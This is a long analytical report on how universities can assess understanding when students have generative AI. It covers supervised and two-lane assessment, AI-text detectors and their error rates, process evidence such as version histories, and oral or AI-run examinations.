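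The OfS says that secure approaches, which prevent students from using AI, "will often be the most effective". It also welcomes assessments that build AI in, if universities design them carefully enough to measure students' own knowledge. Josh Fleming, its director of strategy and delivery, wants "far greater use of AI-free assessment", but the regulator hasn't ordered universities to hold exams. Turner (2026) reports in *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* that Josh Freeman, the OfS's strategy manager, told a webinar that its role is to set a framework, not to tell universities exactly what to do. If a university fails to meet the requirements, the OfS can impose conditions on its registration, fine it, or suspend its access to some public funding.

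McVitty finds the main conclusions fairly obvious and would have liked more help carrying them out. Universities are rebuilding assessment without a plan to follow and with little money. The shortage of money matters for the case for supervision because rooms, invigilators and examiners' time cost more than online submission.

Newton called on universities to end unsupervised remote exams "immediately" in a Policy Exchange report published in August 2026. In 2024, Newton and the Swansea legal scholar Michael Draper had sent Freedom of Information requests to UK universities. Of the 119 that replied, 93 still used online remote exams, according to Times Higher Education's *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears*. Only 10% of institutions used online invigilation for all these exams. About a third of the policies for these exams didn't mention generative AI, and 70%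 of universities planned to keep using them.

These figures are two years old, and a university with one remote exam counts the same as one with hundreds. Remote exams are also the smaller part of the problem. According to the report, 55% of students have taken them, but more than 90% have had take-home essays. A university could stop all remote exams and still award most of its marks for unsupervised work.

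Ofqual has announced that it will soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three English A levels, the main school-leaving qualifications in those subjects. It says that unsupervised extended writing is increasingly hard to authenticate, though it doesn't regard all coursework as vulnerable.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026, according to *Safeguarding standards* (2026), a comment piece on the site QOSHE. It had introduced them during the pandemic and now allows them only in exceptional circumstances. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the regulator for English solicitors replaced the exams that university law schools had run with a single Solicitors Qualifying Exam, so that all candidates would face a consistent standard. Policy Exchange presents this as an example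 of a profession testing candidates again because it can't rely on their degrees.

### Objections to timed exams

Critics say that timed exams, the most common form of supervised assessment, measure the wrong things. The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* points out that an exam hall may confirm who is writing without showing more than a good memory. The association promotes digital assessment, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the point is sound. Students in a timed exam have little room to do research or to revise an argument after finding a flaw in it. A university that relied on timed exams alone would fix one validity problem but create another, construct under-representation. HEPI's *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* warns more generally that superficial changes, such as replacing written work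 with oral presentations, can reproduce the same problems in a new format.

Supervised assessment can take forms other than a closed-book exam. In *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (2026), the assessment specialist Chris Rust complains that the press misread the OfS as calling for a return to "traditional" exams, a word its report uses only once. The regulator's examples of secure assessment also include presentations, practical work and performances. An engineering student could spend a supervised day analysing a plant's hazards with its drawings, reference books and an offline computer. This would be a much better test of hazard analysis than three questions answered from memory, but it would still cover only one day's work.

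Exam scores can also reflect things other than understanding, such as anxiety and handwriting speed. In forty minutes of writing, a student who writes 15 words a minute produces 600 words and one who writes 25 produces 1,000, even if they understand the subject equally well. Typing helps with this, and so does setting a task that most people can finish early. Serrano wanted to spare the Brown students stress, and the case for supervision doesn't make that concern foolish.

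Unlike AI, these effects mostly make people who understand look as if they don't. Suppose that nerves and slow writing reduce the share of people with understanding who do well from 90% to 75%, while supervision keeps the share among everyone else at 10%. Doing well in the exam is still good evidence of understanding, because 92% of those who do well understand, almost as many as before. But doing badly is much weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, because the share of those people who do understand rises from 14% to 29%.

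Allowing a resit fixes much of this problem. If everyone who fails gets one more try with the same odds, a student who passes has an 88% chance of understanding the material, and one who fails twice has only a 10% chance. In practice the results won't be quite this good, because a student who panics in May may panic again in August. Such students may need more time or a different format, such as a practical task. Universities know how to make these adjustments, but they have no way to tell from an unsupervised essay who wrote it.

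The most public objection is that exams are unlike the work graduates will do. Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, said that returning to in-person exams would be "the worst thing we could do as a whole-institution approach". Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) summarises Coate's view that "going analogue" is a poor test of students' skills. Graduates will have AI at work, so an exam without it seems to prepare them for a job that no longer exists. The e-Assessment Association makes a similar argument, noting that teachers rethought what students needed to learn when calculators arrived.

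This argument has some merit, but a realistic take-home task still doesn't show understanding if a model can do it. An employer who wants to know how well someone works with AI needs a test designed for that purpose, and an ordinary essay isn't one. The exam tests something narrower, such as an engineer's ability to spot a wrongly sized relief valve that the model had missed. Some jobs depend on that ability much more than others. Coate's objection also leaves room for compromise, since it is to exams as a policy for a whole institution, which the OfS hasn't asked for.

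A last group of critics accepts that supervision is necessary but denies that it has to happen in person. The e-Assessment Association says that universities can make remote tests secure by checking identities, watching candidates online and locking down their computers. Policy Exchange would allow remote assessment if it were fully secure, so the two sides mainly disagree about how secure it can be. The accountants' decision to send candidates back to exam centres counts against the association, because a global body presumably gives up a lot of convenience by doing so.

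### Securing a few points across a whole degree

The main reply to all these objections is that a university can supervise assessments at enough points in a degree to support the claims it wants to make about its graduates, and leave the rest of the work for learning.

The University of Sydney, where Liu works, calls this a two-lane model. Assessments in the first lane are secure and test what students can do themselves, while those in the second are open to AI. Duke Kunshan University says the lanes differ in purpose, with Sydney controlling conditions where it needs verified evidence of learning and relaxing them elsewhere. The University of Bath has a two-lane model too. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) explains that every assessment there must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or be designed on the assumption that students will use AI.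 The University of Glasgow similarly distinguishes supervised from unsupervised scenarios. These models exclude take-home essays that ban AI.

A few supervised tasks can provide strong evidence of understanding. In the worked example, one good supervised piece raises the chance of understanding from 60% to 93%, and a second, if the two are independent, raises it to 99%. Ten good take-home pieces, when everyone who lacks understanding uses AI, raise it only to 73%. It would take about 38 to provide as much evidence as one supervised piece. In practice, take-home work probably provides even less evidence, because a student who uses AI for one essay will probably use it for the next. Supervised tasks aren't fully independent either. They need to differ from each other, because two exams that both test recall will fail to identify a student who can recite the theory of runaway reactions but can't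 apply it to a new vessel.

Someone also has to plan supervised assessments across the whole degree. Corbin and colleagues suggest judging validity across a module, with later tasks that build on earlier work, and the same idea extends to a full programme. A chemical engineering student could prepare a hazard analysis at home with any tools. Three weeks later, in a supervised room, the student would get the analysis back with the batch size doubled and have to work out what changes. The take-home work would serve as preparation, and students who had let a model write it would have a strong reason to study it beforehand.

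Applying this view consistently is hard in universities where each module has its own staff and habits. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment, says that practice varies between schools and modules, and warns that this can threaten standards when students on the same degree have inconsistent experiences. For example, two students who chose different options could graduate with the same degree, one after eight secure assessments and the other after two.

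Averaging marks can also defeat this design. Suppose open work counts for 70% of a degree and secure work for 30%. A student who averages 75 on the open work and 30 on the secure work finishes with 61.5, which is an upper second-class degree at most UK universities. The secure assessments showed that the student didn't understand the subject, but the average hid this. To prevent that, a university has to require students to pass the secure assessments separately.

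Some teachers have stopped treating homework as evidence of understanding. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, no longer grades homework for correctness, so a perfect solution copied from a model earns no more than an honest but incorrect attempt. This fits the Turkish trial, where scores in practice sessions ranked the groups in the wrong order. Students may skip work that doesn't affect their grade. A supervised exam at the end of the course gives them a reason to do it, but the exam may come too late for someone who doesn't realize until then how little they learned from practice.

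Having fewer secure assessments also makes each one count for more, which brings back the problem of anxiety. Spreading them over several years and allowing resits both help. But testing students more often, though fairer, leaves them less uninterrupted time to learn.

### What such a degree can certify

An employer can draw fairly specific conclusions from a degree with well-chosen secure points, for example that a graduate, working without AI, analysed an unfamiliar reactor, explained why one hazard mattered more than another and found the errors in someone else's calculation. These conclusions hold as of the date of the assessment, so a first-year exam is weaker evidence about a student graduating three years later than a final-year exam is. Marks from the open lane are evidence of what the student produced with whatever help was available.

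A single average mixes these claims together. Policy Exchange's report recommends more detailed degree classifications that show what a graduate has learned. The e-Assessment Association rejects much of the rest of that report, but it also wants employers to see what a graduate has demonstrated and how. The simplest way to do this would be to list secure and open marks separately on the transcript. This would embarrass some universities at first, but that may be a reason in its favour.

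Some abilities are hard to test under supervision. A supervised task can test whether a student finds the flaws in a hazard analysis, but it can't easily show whether the student would have thought to investigate a forgotten pipe in a plant with thousands of them. It can't show whether a historian will spend a month on an archive that turns out to be useless and then find a better question, or whether a programmer can keep a large system coherent while its requirements change. Even a full day is too short for someone to go seriously wrong in a project and recover. Universities have traditionally assessed these abilities through dissertations and long projects, which students do mostly unobserved. To keep certifying them, a university has to supervise people for weeks, as a laboratory or a work placement sometimes can, or find better evidence about work that it didn't watch.

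## The view that evaluators can establish who or what made the work

Some evaluators would rather look for evidence of who or what produced dissertations, coursework and long reports than stop setting them. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest UK exam boards, values coursework because students can use it to demonstrate skills that exams can't assess. On this view, the problem is that markers no longer know where an essay came from, not that essays are a poor test. If they could find out, a good essay would show as much about the student's understanding as it used to.

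People who hold this view admit that the checks are sometimes wrong. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, compares detectors to cars, which countries regulate rather than ban even though they cause accidents. Hao works for ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL tests and needs some way to authenticate essays. Ansari describes a similar argument by Curtis, who wants universities to keep a category of work in which students may use AI within limits. Curtis would enforce those limits with several kinds of imperfect evidence, including detectors. Curtis also rejects Dawson and colleagues' claim that a high-stakes assessment has little value if it can't prevent AI use.

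### Classifiers and watermarks

Most detectors are classifiers, programs trained on texts by people and texts by AI models to tell the two apart. Some classifiers use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. After "the relief valve failed to", "open" is a probable word and "sing" isn't. AI models tend to produce probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity. It also varies less from sentence to sentence than human writing. Other classifiers are themselves language models that learn their own cues from labelled examples. Hao says these are usually slightly more accurate, but their results are harder to explain and they can do much worse on unfamiliar topics or text from new AI models.

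In Hao's test, detectors trained on essays from older OpenAI models mostly identified essays by the other older models but did poorly on those by o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models did well on every one. Detectors can therefore keep up with new models, but only if developers keep retraining them.

A detector's score is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage of windows it flags. A score of 100% means it flagged every window, but a person could still have written some of the sentences.

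A watermark is a statistical signal that an AI company adds while its model is writing. In one common design, the software divides the possible next words into two lists and nudges the model towards one of them. If each list contains half the words, a person who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage, give or take 7. Chance would be an extremely unlikely explanation for 140.

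A watermark is good evidence that AI produced the text, but the absence of one shows very little. The writer may have used a model that doesn't add watermarks, and Hao notes that even modest editing can weaken or erase the signal. Universities also can't add watermarks themselves, so they depend on every major AI company to do it, including those that publish models for anyone to run and modify.

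### Writing records and unexpected scores

Process evidence, such as drafts, version histories and keystroke logs, shows how a text was written. A version history stores earlier states of a document, so a reader can see whether a paragraph grew over four days or appeared complete in one second. A keystroke log records each key press and its timing. According to Hao, people composing a text pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise much more than people copying out a finished text. Typing rhythm is also distinctive enough to help check whether the same person wrote two essays.

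Evaluators can use statistical checks to find inconsistent results. Suppose a test has ten easy and ten hard questions, and a candidate of middling ability has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 20% chance on each hard one. That candidate would typically get nine easy and two hard questions right, for a total of 11. A candidate who got five easy and six hard questions right would have the same total, but someone of middling ability would get five or fewer easy questions and six or more hard ones right only about once in 100,000 times. The candidate may have seen some of the hard questions beforehand.

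AI help may leave no such pattern, because a model can answer easy and hard questions equally well. The evaluator then has to compare the work with the same person's supervised work. If coursework and exam scores correlate at 0.59, as unsupervised and supervised exams did in Chan and Ahn's courses, a student two standard deviations above average on coursework should score about 1.2 standard deviations above average in the exam. An exam score one standard deviation below average would be surprising, but three or four in 1,000 honest students would fall that far below their predicted scores. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it can't establish who or what did the coursework.

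When the questions are fixed, evaluators can also generate a large pool of AI essays for each question, for example 200, and check whether submitted essays overlap with them, as Hao and a colleague do. This suits a test like the GRE but not a university where lecturers set new questions every term.

### Accuracy in recent tests

Detectors got their bad reputation in 2023, when Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools and none reached 80% accuracy. The best commercial products are now far better at recognising text that comes straight from a model. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of them. They proposed that evaluators decide what false positive rate (the share of human texts flagged as AI) they will tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to match. Only Pangram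 could keep that rate to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. An older open-source detector did little better than guessing.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 experienced writers wrote before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, got the same result with research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applicants' essays for an American master's programme, which are closer to coursework.

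| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prose (Epoch AI) | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% |
| Research abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | Pangram | 0% | 3% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 16% |
| Admissions essays (Isley and colleagues) | Pangram | 0–0.1% | Unknown |
| | GPTZero | 0.1–0.3% | Unknown |

A detector that makes no errors in a small test may still make some in wider use. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, but a detector with a true error rate of 1% would do the same about one time in seven. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides much stronger evidence that false positives can be rare. A newer version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common, although the rate may differ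 for student essays.

Small error rates also add up over many pieces of work. In Isley and colleagues' study, each applicant submitted five essays, and GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those who applied before ChatGPT. Pangram would have flagged 12% of the applicants in 2022 if an evaluator also counted its "mixed" verdict as a sign of AI use. If the false-flag rate is 1% per essay and errors are independent, a student who writes 40 honest essays during a degree has a one-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 4%.

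All these false positive rates come from old texts, because nobody can be sure that a recent text is free of AI. Pangram flagged 15% of Karr and colleagues' abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates of 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of the theologians may have used AI, or the detector may do worse on current theological prose, and nobody can tell which from the scores.

Detectors miss more AI-written text when someone tries to fool them. In Epoch AI's test, three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which models imitated a particular author's style. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram held up well against deliberate disguise in 2025, but in a later test by Karr and colleagues, disguised text evaded both Pangram and GPTZero almost completely. Detectors are therefore best at catching people who don't try to hide their use of AI. There may be many such people, but they probably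 aren't the ones evaluators worry about most.

Human readers do worse than good software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero classified as AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Edited text and non-native writers

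Much of the disagreement about detectors concerns text that a person wrote and AI then polished. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the wording of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38%. But *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram classified 75% of polished peer reviews in a difficult test set as human, while GPTZero classified 10.5% as human. The organisers of a track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, polished ten extracts from older papers in several ways, and Pangram flagged none of them.

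These results probably differ because "polishing" covers anything from correcting commas to rewriting every sentence. Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which is well beyond proofreading. A rule that allows AI for polishing but not for writing needs a boundary somewhere in that range, and current detectors don't put it in a consistent place.

Non-native speakers have particular reason to worry about being wrongly accused of using AI. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native speakers, written for the TOEFL English test, through seven AI detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%, even though AI had now contributed to them. Critics still cite the 61% figure, but *Who Wrote This?* cautions that it may not apply to current systems.

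Newer studies of carefully built detectors found no such bias. Hao cites two from 2024 that Hao and colleagues ran on a large dataset. Isley and colleagues, who have no obvious stake in the result, found that false positives were no more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

False positive rates depend heavily on the detector, though. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. The rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editors' corrections raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, even though the author and the argument hadn't changed. This shows that some detectors respond to style. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't establish whether detectors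 falsely flag non-native writers more often.

A fair detector could still flag non-native speakers more often if they use AI more often to correct their English. In Isley and colleagues' study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic applicants in 2025. The programme they applied to prohibited AI. Where the rules allow AI for language help, many of the people flagged would be non-native speakers who had followed the rules.

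### How many flags are false

When a detector flags a script as AI-written, an evaluator needs to know how likely the flag is to be right, and can't work that out from the false positive rate alone. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 scripts, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 scripts correctly and 45 wrongly, so one flag in three is false. With a false positive rate of 1%, it flags only 9 wrongly, or one flag in eleven.

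The share of flags that are false also depends on how common AI writing is. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 scripts, about half the flags or more would be false even if only 1% of the human-written scripts were wrongly flagged.

| False positive rate | False share of flags, 100 AI scripts | False share of flags, 10 AI scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 85% |
| 1% | 9% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

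A flag is weaker evidence that a student used AI in a class where hardly anyone does than in one where many do. The evaluator usually doesn't know how common AI use is there.

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can wrongly flag many assignments at a large university. Turnitin, one of the most widely used detectors, reports a false positive rate below 1% per document, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026, after a detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), a university memo estimated that almost 1,500 of the flags were probably false. That estimate assumes a 1% false positive rate and that people wrote nearly all the assignments, so it suggests the possible scale of the problem rather than measuring it. A third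 of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

### What complaints bodies and regulators accept

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints about universities in England and Wales, doesn't forbid AI detectors. Its *Casework Note* on AI and misconduct says that the burden of proof is on the university. The university should show the student the detector's report, understand the software's limits and weigh the report against other evidence. It can ask for notes and drafts. It should let the student respond to its interpretation of a file's metadata, and tell them which earlier assignments it has compared the work with. Panels should also consider whether disability or a first language other than English has made the student's writing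 look suspicious.

The standard of proof is the balance of probability, which protects students less than it seems to. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scripts were written by AI, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the other 900. Two in three flags are then correct, so a panel that relied on flags alone could meet the standard and still punish 45 innocent students. Other evidence can strengthen a case considerably. If students who used AI are four times as likely as others to have no notes or drafts, the probability that a flagged student used AI rises from 67% to 89% when the student has none. A second detector would add less, because it may make the same mistakes.

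Detectors can also contradict each other. At Adelphi University in New York, Turnitin rated an undergraduate's essay "100 per cent" AI-generated, while two other detectors judged it entirely human. A New York court annulled the finding in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026). *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of 1,000 articles. In 108 of those, Pangram classified the article as AI and GPTZero classified it as human.

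Ofqual takes much the same position as the OIA. In its April advice note, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), it tells exam boards to treat statistical and technological tools as evidence "rather than as sole determinants". It also warns that moderators who concentrate on catching AI may do the rest of their job less well. A board may need to remove or replace an assessment if no effective or proportionate check exists. Yet in March Ofqual had asked the boards to strengthen detection and authenticate coursework more rigorously, and its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told a conference that AI use is "getting harder and harder to detect" (Booth, 2026, *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI*). Ofqual is asking for more detection even though it expects detection to become less effective, which may explain why it now also wants to change some coursework.

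NeurIPS went further than either body would allow. In 2026 its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for light editing. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review, 77 of them solely because of their score from the AI detector Pangram, and asked for evidence about another 123. They had checked the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored as high as 50%. Most of the flags were probably accurate, but the burden of proof fell on the authors, and most rejected authors had no ordinary right of appeal. A conference can perhaps justify this more easily than a university, because a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere.

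### Four propositions about redesign and detection

An opinion post from September 2026 argued that evaluators should instead presume AI use and stop asking about it. Ansari tested this argument by turning it into four propositions and comparing them with 41 research and sector sources and 55 policy documents, mostly from universities.

The first proposition is that where AI can do a task, redesigning the task is more sustainable than detecting or banning AI. Ansari found good support for this, provided the new task includes a way to confirm what the student can do. Of the 23 policy documents that take a position on detectors, 16 reject them, five accept them only as an indicator and one relies on supervision instead. Only United Arab Emirates University requires staff to use detectors.

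The second proposition is that asking students whether and how much they used AI produces little useful information. The results were mixed. Many institutions require a declaration, but at one UK business school 74% of students didn't complete it. The third proposition, that evaluators should test unaided ability directly in controlled conditions, held up for part of a degree but didn't justify supervising every assessment. The fourth applies the same logic to peer review, proposing that editors judge a review by its quality rather than by how much of it a person typed. Ansari found too little evidence to test this proposition properly.

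The count of policies shows what institutions believe about detectors, and they could all be wrong. Ansari's main evidence that detectors don't work is the two studies from 2023, which are out of date for unedited AI text. The sample also leans heavily towards the UK, and a language model proposed the codes, which only Ansari checked. Still, the universities that reject detectors have better reasons than the old error rates. Detectors handle edited text inconsistently, determined users can evade them, and even a perfect detector would show only whether AI produced the text, not whether the student understands it.

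### Origin and understanding

An evaluator can know who wrote a text without knowing whether that person understands it. Students can write an essay themselves by imitating a model answer, without understanding it. An engineer who understands a reactor thoroughly can have AI draft the hazard analysis, check every line and sign it. Karr and colleagues illustrate the point with one student who develops an argument and uses AI to improve the language, and another who has AI produce everything, and a detector may well flag both.

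The worked example with Bayes' rule shows how much evaluators can learn from knowing whether AI produced the work. Of 100 people, 60 understand the subject. Suppose half of those who understand and half of those who don't use AI, and a perfect detector identifies every AI text. Of the 29 good pieces written without AI, 27 come from people who understand (93%), compared with 27 of the 44 good pieces written with AI (61%).

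Knowing a work's origin is useful, but a flag barely changes the probability that the person understands the subject, so someone has to check that another way. Penalizing everyone whose work is flagged would punish 27 people who understand the subject along with 17 who don't.

Defenders of process evidence can fairly reply that a record of the work can show more than its origin. Suppose the version history of a hazard analysis shows that the engineer first treated loss of stirring as the main danger, added a temperature calculation the next day, and then moved loss of cooling to the top and rewrote the safeguards. Finding an error and working out what follows from it are parts of understanding, and the history shows the engineer doing both. NeurIPS asked for similar evidence for its 123 doubtful papers. Authors had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's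 largest edits, and the final paper. They then had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

The record's weakness is that it covers only the document. A model in another window may have pointed out that loss of cooling was worse, and the history would look the same. Ansari notes that students working at home can also reconstruct drafts afterwards. This takes more work with a keystroke log, but the log records only typing, and a person can type out someone else's reasoning with plenty of pauses. Honest people may also have thin records if they plan on paper or think for a week and then write quickly.

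Students may reasonably object to software that logs every key they press for three months, and a marker with 100 dissertations can't read 100 version histories closely. It makes more sense to keep the records and consult them only when there is doubt or a lot at stake. They are most useful for finding particular decisions, such as the engineer's change of mind about stirring, that the evaluator can then ask the author to explain.

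## The view that authors should be questioned about their work

A version history can show that an engineer moved loss of cooling to the top of a hazard analysis, but it may not show whether the engineer knew why. On this view, evaluators should let people produce the work with any tools they like, then question them about it without AI and judge their understanding by the answers. The document still matters in its own right.

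The evaluator no longer has to find out who or what wrote the document. An engineer who checked an AI's draft carefully should be able to explain it, while one who sent it on without reading it usually won't be able to.

In the worked example with Bayes' rule, when everyone who lacks understanding uses AI, there is a 61% chance that a good piece of work came from someone who understands the subject. Suppose an examiner questions everyone who submitted one of the 88 good pieces, and 90% of those who understand the subject answer well, compared with 20% of those who don't understand it. Good answers then raise the chance of understanding to 88%, and poor answers lower it to 17%. The 90% and 20% rates are invented, and the case for questioning depends on whether real questions can separate people that well.

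### What a good question asks

Suppose a student submits this short Python function, which an AI model may have written. It takes a list of reactor temperatures, one reading per minute, and returns the position of the first reading that is more than 5 degrees above the one before it.

```
def first_alarm(temps):
    for i in range(1, len(temps)):
        if temps[i] - temps[i-1] > 5:
            return i
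    return None
```

"What does this function do?" is a weak question, because the student could have read a model's summary before the exam. A better question asks for a reason, such as why the loop starts at 1 rather than 0. It starts at 1 because the function compares each reading with the previous one, and the first reading (number 0 in Python) has none. A student who knows Python well might add that starting at 0 wouldn't cause an error, but Python would compare the first reading with the last one in the list, which could set off a false alarm.

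The examiner could then ask what happens if the plant installs a sensor that records every ten seconds. A temperature climbing by 12 degrees a minute would rise by only 2 degrees between readings, so the alarm would never go off. The student should see that the function has to use a lower threshold or compare readings a minute apart.

Finally, the examiner could ask what dangerous rise the function would miss even with the original sensor. A steady rise of 4 degrees a minute would add 240 degrees in an hour without triggering the alarm. Asking "Would it miss a slow, steady rise?" would give away the weakness the student is supposed to find. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, therefore give full credit only for points that students raise without specific prompting.

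Even before ChatGPT, many students with working programs couldn't answer questions about them. In autumn 2020, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen questioned adults on a Finnish online course about programs they had just submitted (*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, 2021). About a third got at least one question wrong. Among students whose code passed every automatic test in the first exercise, 27 got at least one question wrong and 45 got them all right. Only one student with working code couldn't name the function's two inputs, but 19 couldn't say where their values came from, so asking only for the names would have missed almost all the students who struggled.

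The answers to the first exercise also helped predict how students did later. Among students whose code worked, those with correct answers earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those with a wrong answer. After the second exercise, on loops, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some students may have understood more than their answers showed. Many weren't native English speakers, and any answer earned the points, so students had little reason to answer carefully.

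### From vivas to AI examiners

Universities have long used oral defences, or vivas, to examine doctoral theses. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a much shorter version for a first programming course. A teaching assistant spends half a minute greeting the student, then asks one question about the problem and two about the solution in plain English, with the code out of sight. They then run the program and discuss three questions about the code. The interview takes six and a half minutes, and the assistant rates the student's understanding as clear, partial or absent.

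Some universities question students only when they doubt who wrote the work. Ansari gives King's College London and University College London as examples of this "investigatory" viva. The University of the Witwatersrand and ZHAW, a Swiss university, recommend oral defences more generally, in place of tasks that AI can do entirely. Of Ansari's 55 policy documents, 21 mention oral or process checks. European business schools are also bringing back oral defences, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). Questioning everyone is fairer and probably gives better evidence, because a student who feels accused may answer badly out of fear.

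Evaluators can also ask short written questions. In the design that Peh and colleagues propose, the candidate submits the work, the system locks it and switches the AI off, and the candidate answers questions about what the work says or does. An answer counts as right if it describes the work correctly, even when the work is wrong. A student who explains that the alarm function misses slow rises would get full marks for the answer and lose marks for the function. Evaluators can therefore distinguish submitting bad work from not knowing what one has submitted, which a single mark would combine.

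A third approach adds a second task. Roe, Perkins and Giray (2025), in *Assessment Twins*, propose pairs of tasks that test the same learning outcomes in different ways, close together in time, so that the results can be checked against each other. A teacher works out where AI could do an existing task, then chooses a second task to go with it. For example, the teacher might pair an essay with an oral defence, group discussion or practical demonstration. The marking schemes also have to depend on each other, because averaging the two marks would hide any disagreement between them. TaxProf Blog's *An Interesting Approach to Solving the AI Misuse Conundrum Regarding Take-Home Projects* (2026) recommends the idea to law teachers who don't want to give up long assignments. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of resources and still needs testing.

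Software can also do the questioning. The idea of generating questions from a student's own program goes back at least to *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021), but language models can also follow up on the answers. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI examiner that reads the student's code and asks three typed questions about specific lines over 16 minutes. The questions get harder after good answers and easier after poor ones. A separate AI grader marks the transcript without direct access to the code, so that elegant code doesn't make a weak explanation look better.

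*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes replacing a final exam at New York University's business school with a spoken one. An AI voice asked students about their own projects and then about a case from the course. Three models from different companies marked each transcript separately, then revised their marks after reading each other's marks and reasons. The AI voice had only a summary of each project, so it couldn't ask about a particular slide or line of code.

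### What the trials found

Sarne and colleagues ran the largest of the AI trials, with 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students could use AI to write their programs. On the two exercises with automatic tests, the median score was 100, so the tests barely distinguished between students. The examination scores varied much more. On the last exercise, the examination scores were almost uncorrelated with a separate AI reviewer's scores for code quality (−0.07), but moderately correlated with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). The code-quality scores had no detectable correlation with those grades.

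So the students' answers showed something that their code didn't, though it may not have been only understanding. Average grades also reflect diligence, and perhaps coursework that AI helped to write. Students who typed longer answers got higher scores, and controlling for length reduced the correlation between scores and average grades to 0.35. Nobody compared the AI's scores with those of human examiners.

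Individual cases show both the promise of questioning students about their work and a possible weakness. One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-written, but the student explained it well and scored 92. Another couldn't explain a command that ended a loop in their program, and said they hadn't written that line. That student still scored 69, which seems generous.

The AI grader was consistent when it re-marked 50 transcripts five times each, with all five scores falling within five points of one another for 44 of them. But a student's scores in two different examinations correlated at only 0.31. Human examiners didn't do noticeably better in a course of 628 students that Ellis and colleagues studied in 2026. According to Sarne and colleagues, scores on two five-minute oral exams there correlated at 0.34.

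Ipeirotis and Rizakos found that their three AI graders initially gave identical scores on 29% of the marking criteria in the first group of students and 49% in the second. After the graders read each other's assessments, agreement rose to 74% and 86%. The earlier figures are the better guide to reliability, because graders who have seen each other's marks are no longer independent. In an informal check that was not blind, the instructor's own marks were closer to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them.

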